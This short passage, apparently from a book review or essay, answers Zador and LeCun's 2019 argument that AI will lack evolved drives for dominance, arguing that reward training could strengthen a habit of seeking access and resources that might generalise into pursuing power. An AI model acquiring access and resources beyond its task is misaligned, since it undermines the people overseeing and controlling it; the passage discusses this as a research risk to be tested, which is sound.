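*The Selfish Machine* describes a 2019 argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI systems have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because these systems will not be products of natural selection. They are right that we can't assume machines share motives that evolved in us, but a similar drive could arise in a model from a different cause. If gaining access and resources helps a model finish the tasks it gets rewards for, training may strengthen the habit of seeking them, even if nobody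 rewards dominance itself. Researchers would have to test the model to learn whether that habit had become a general pursuit of power.
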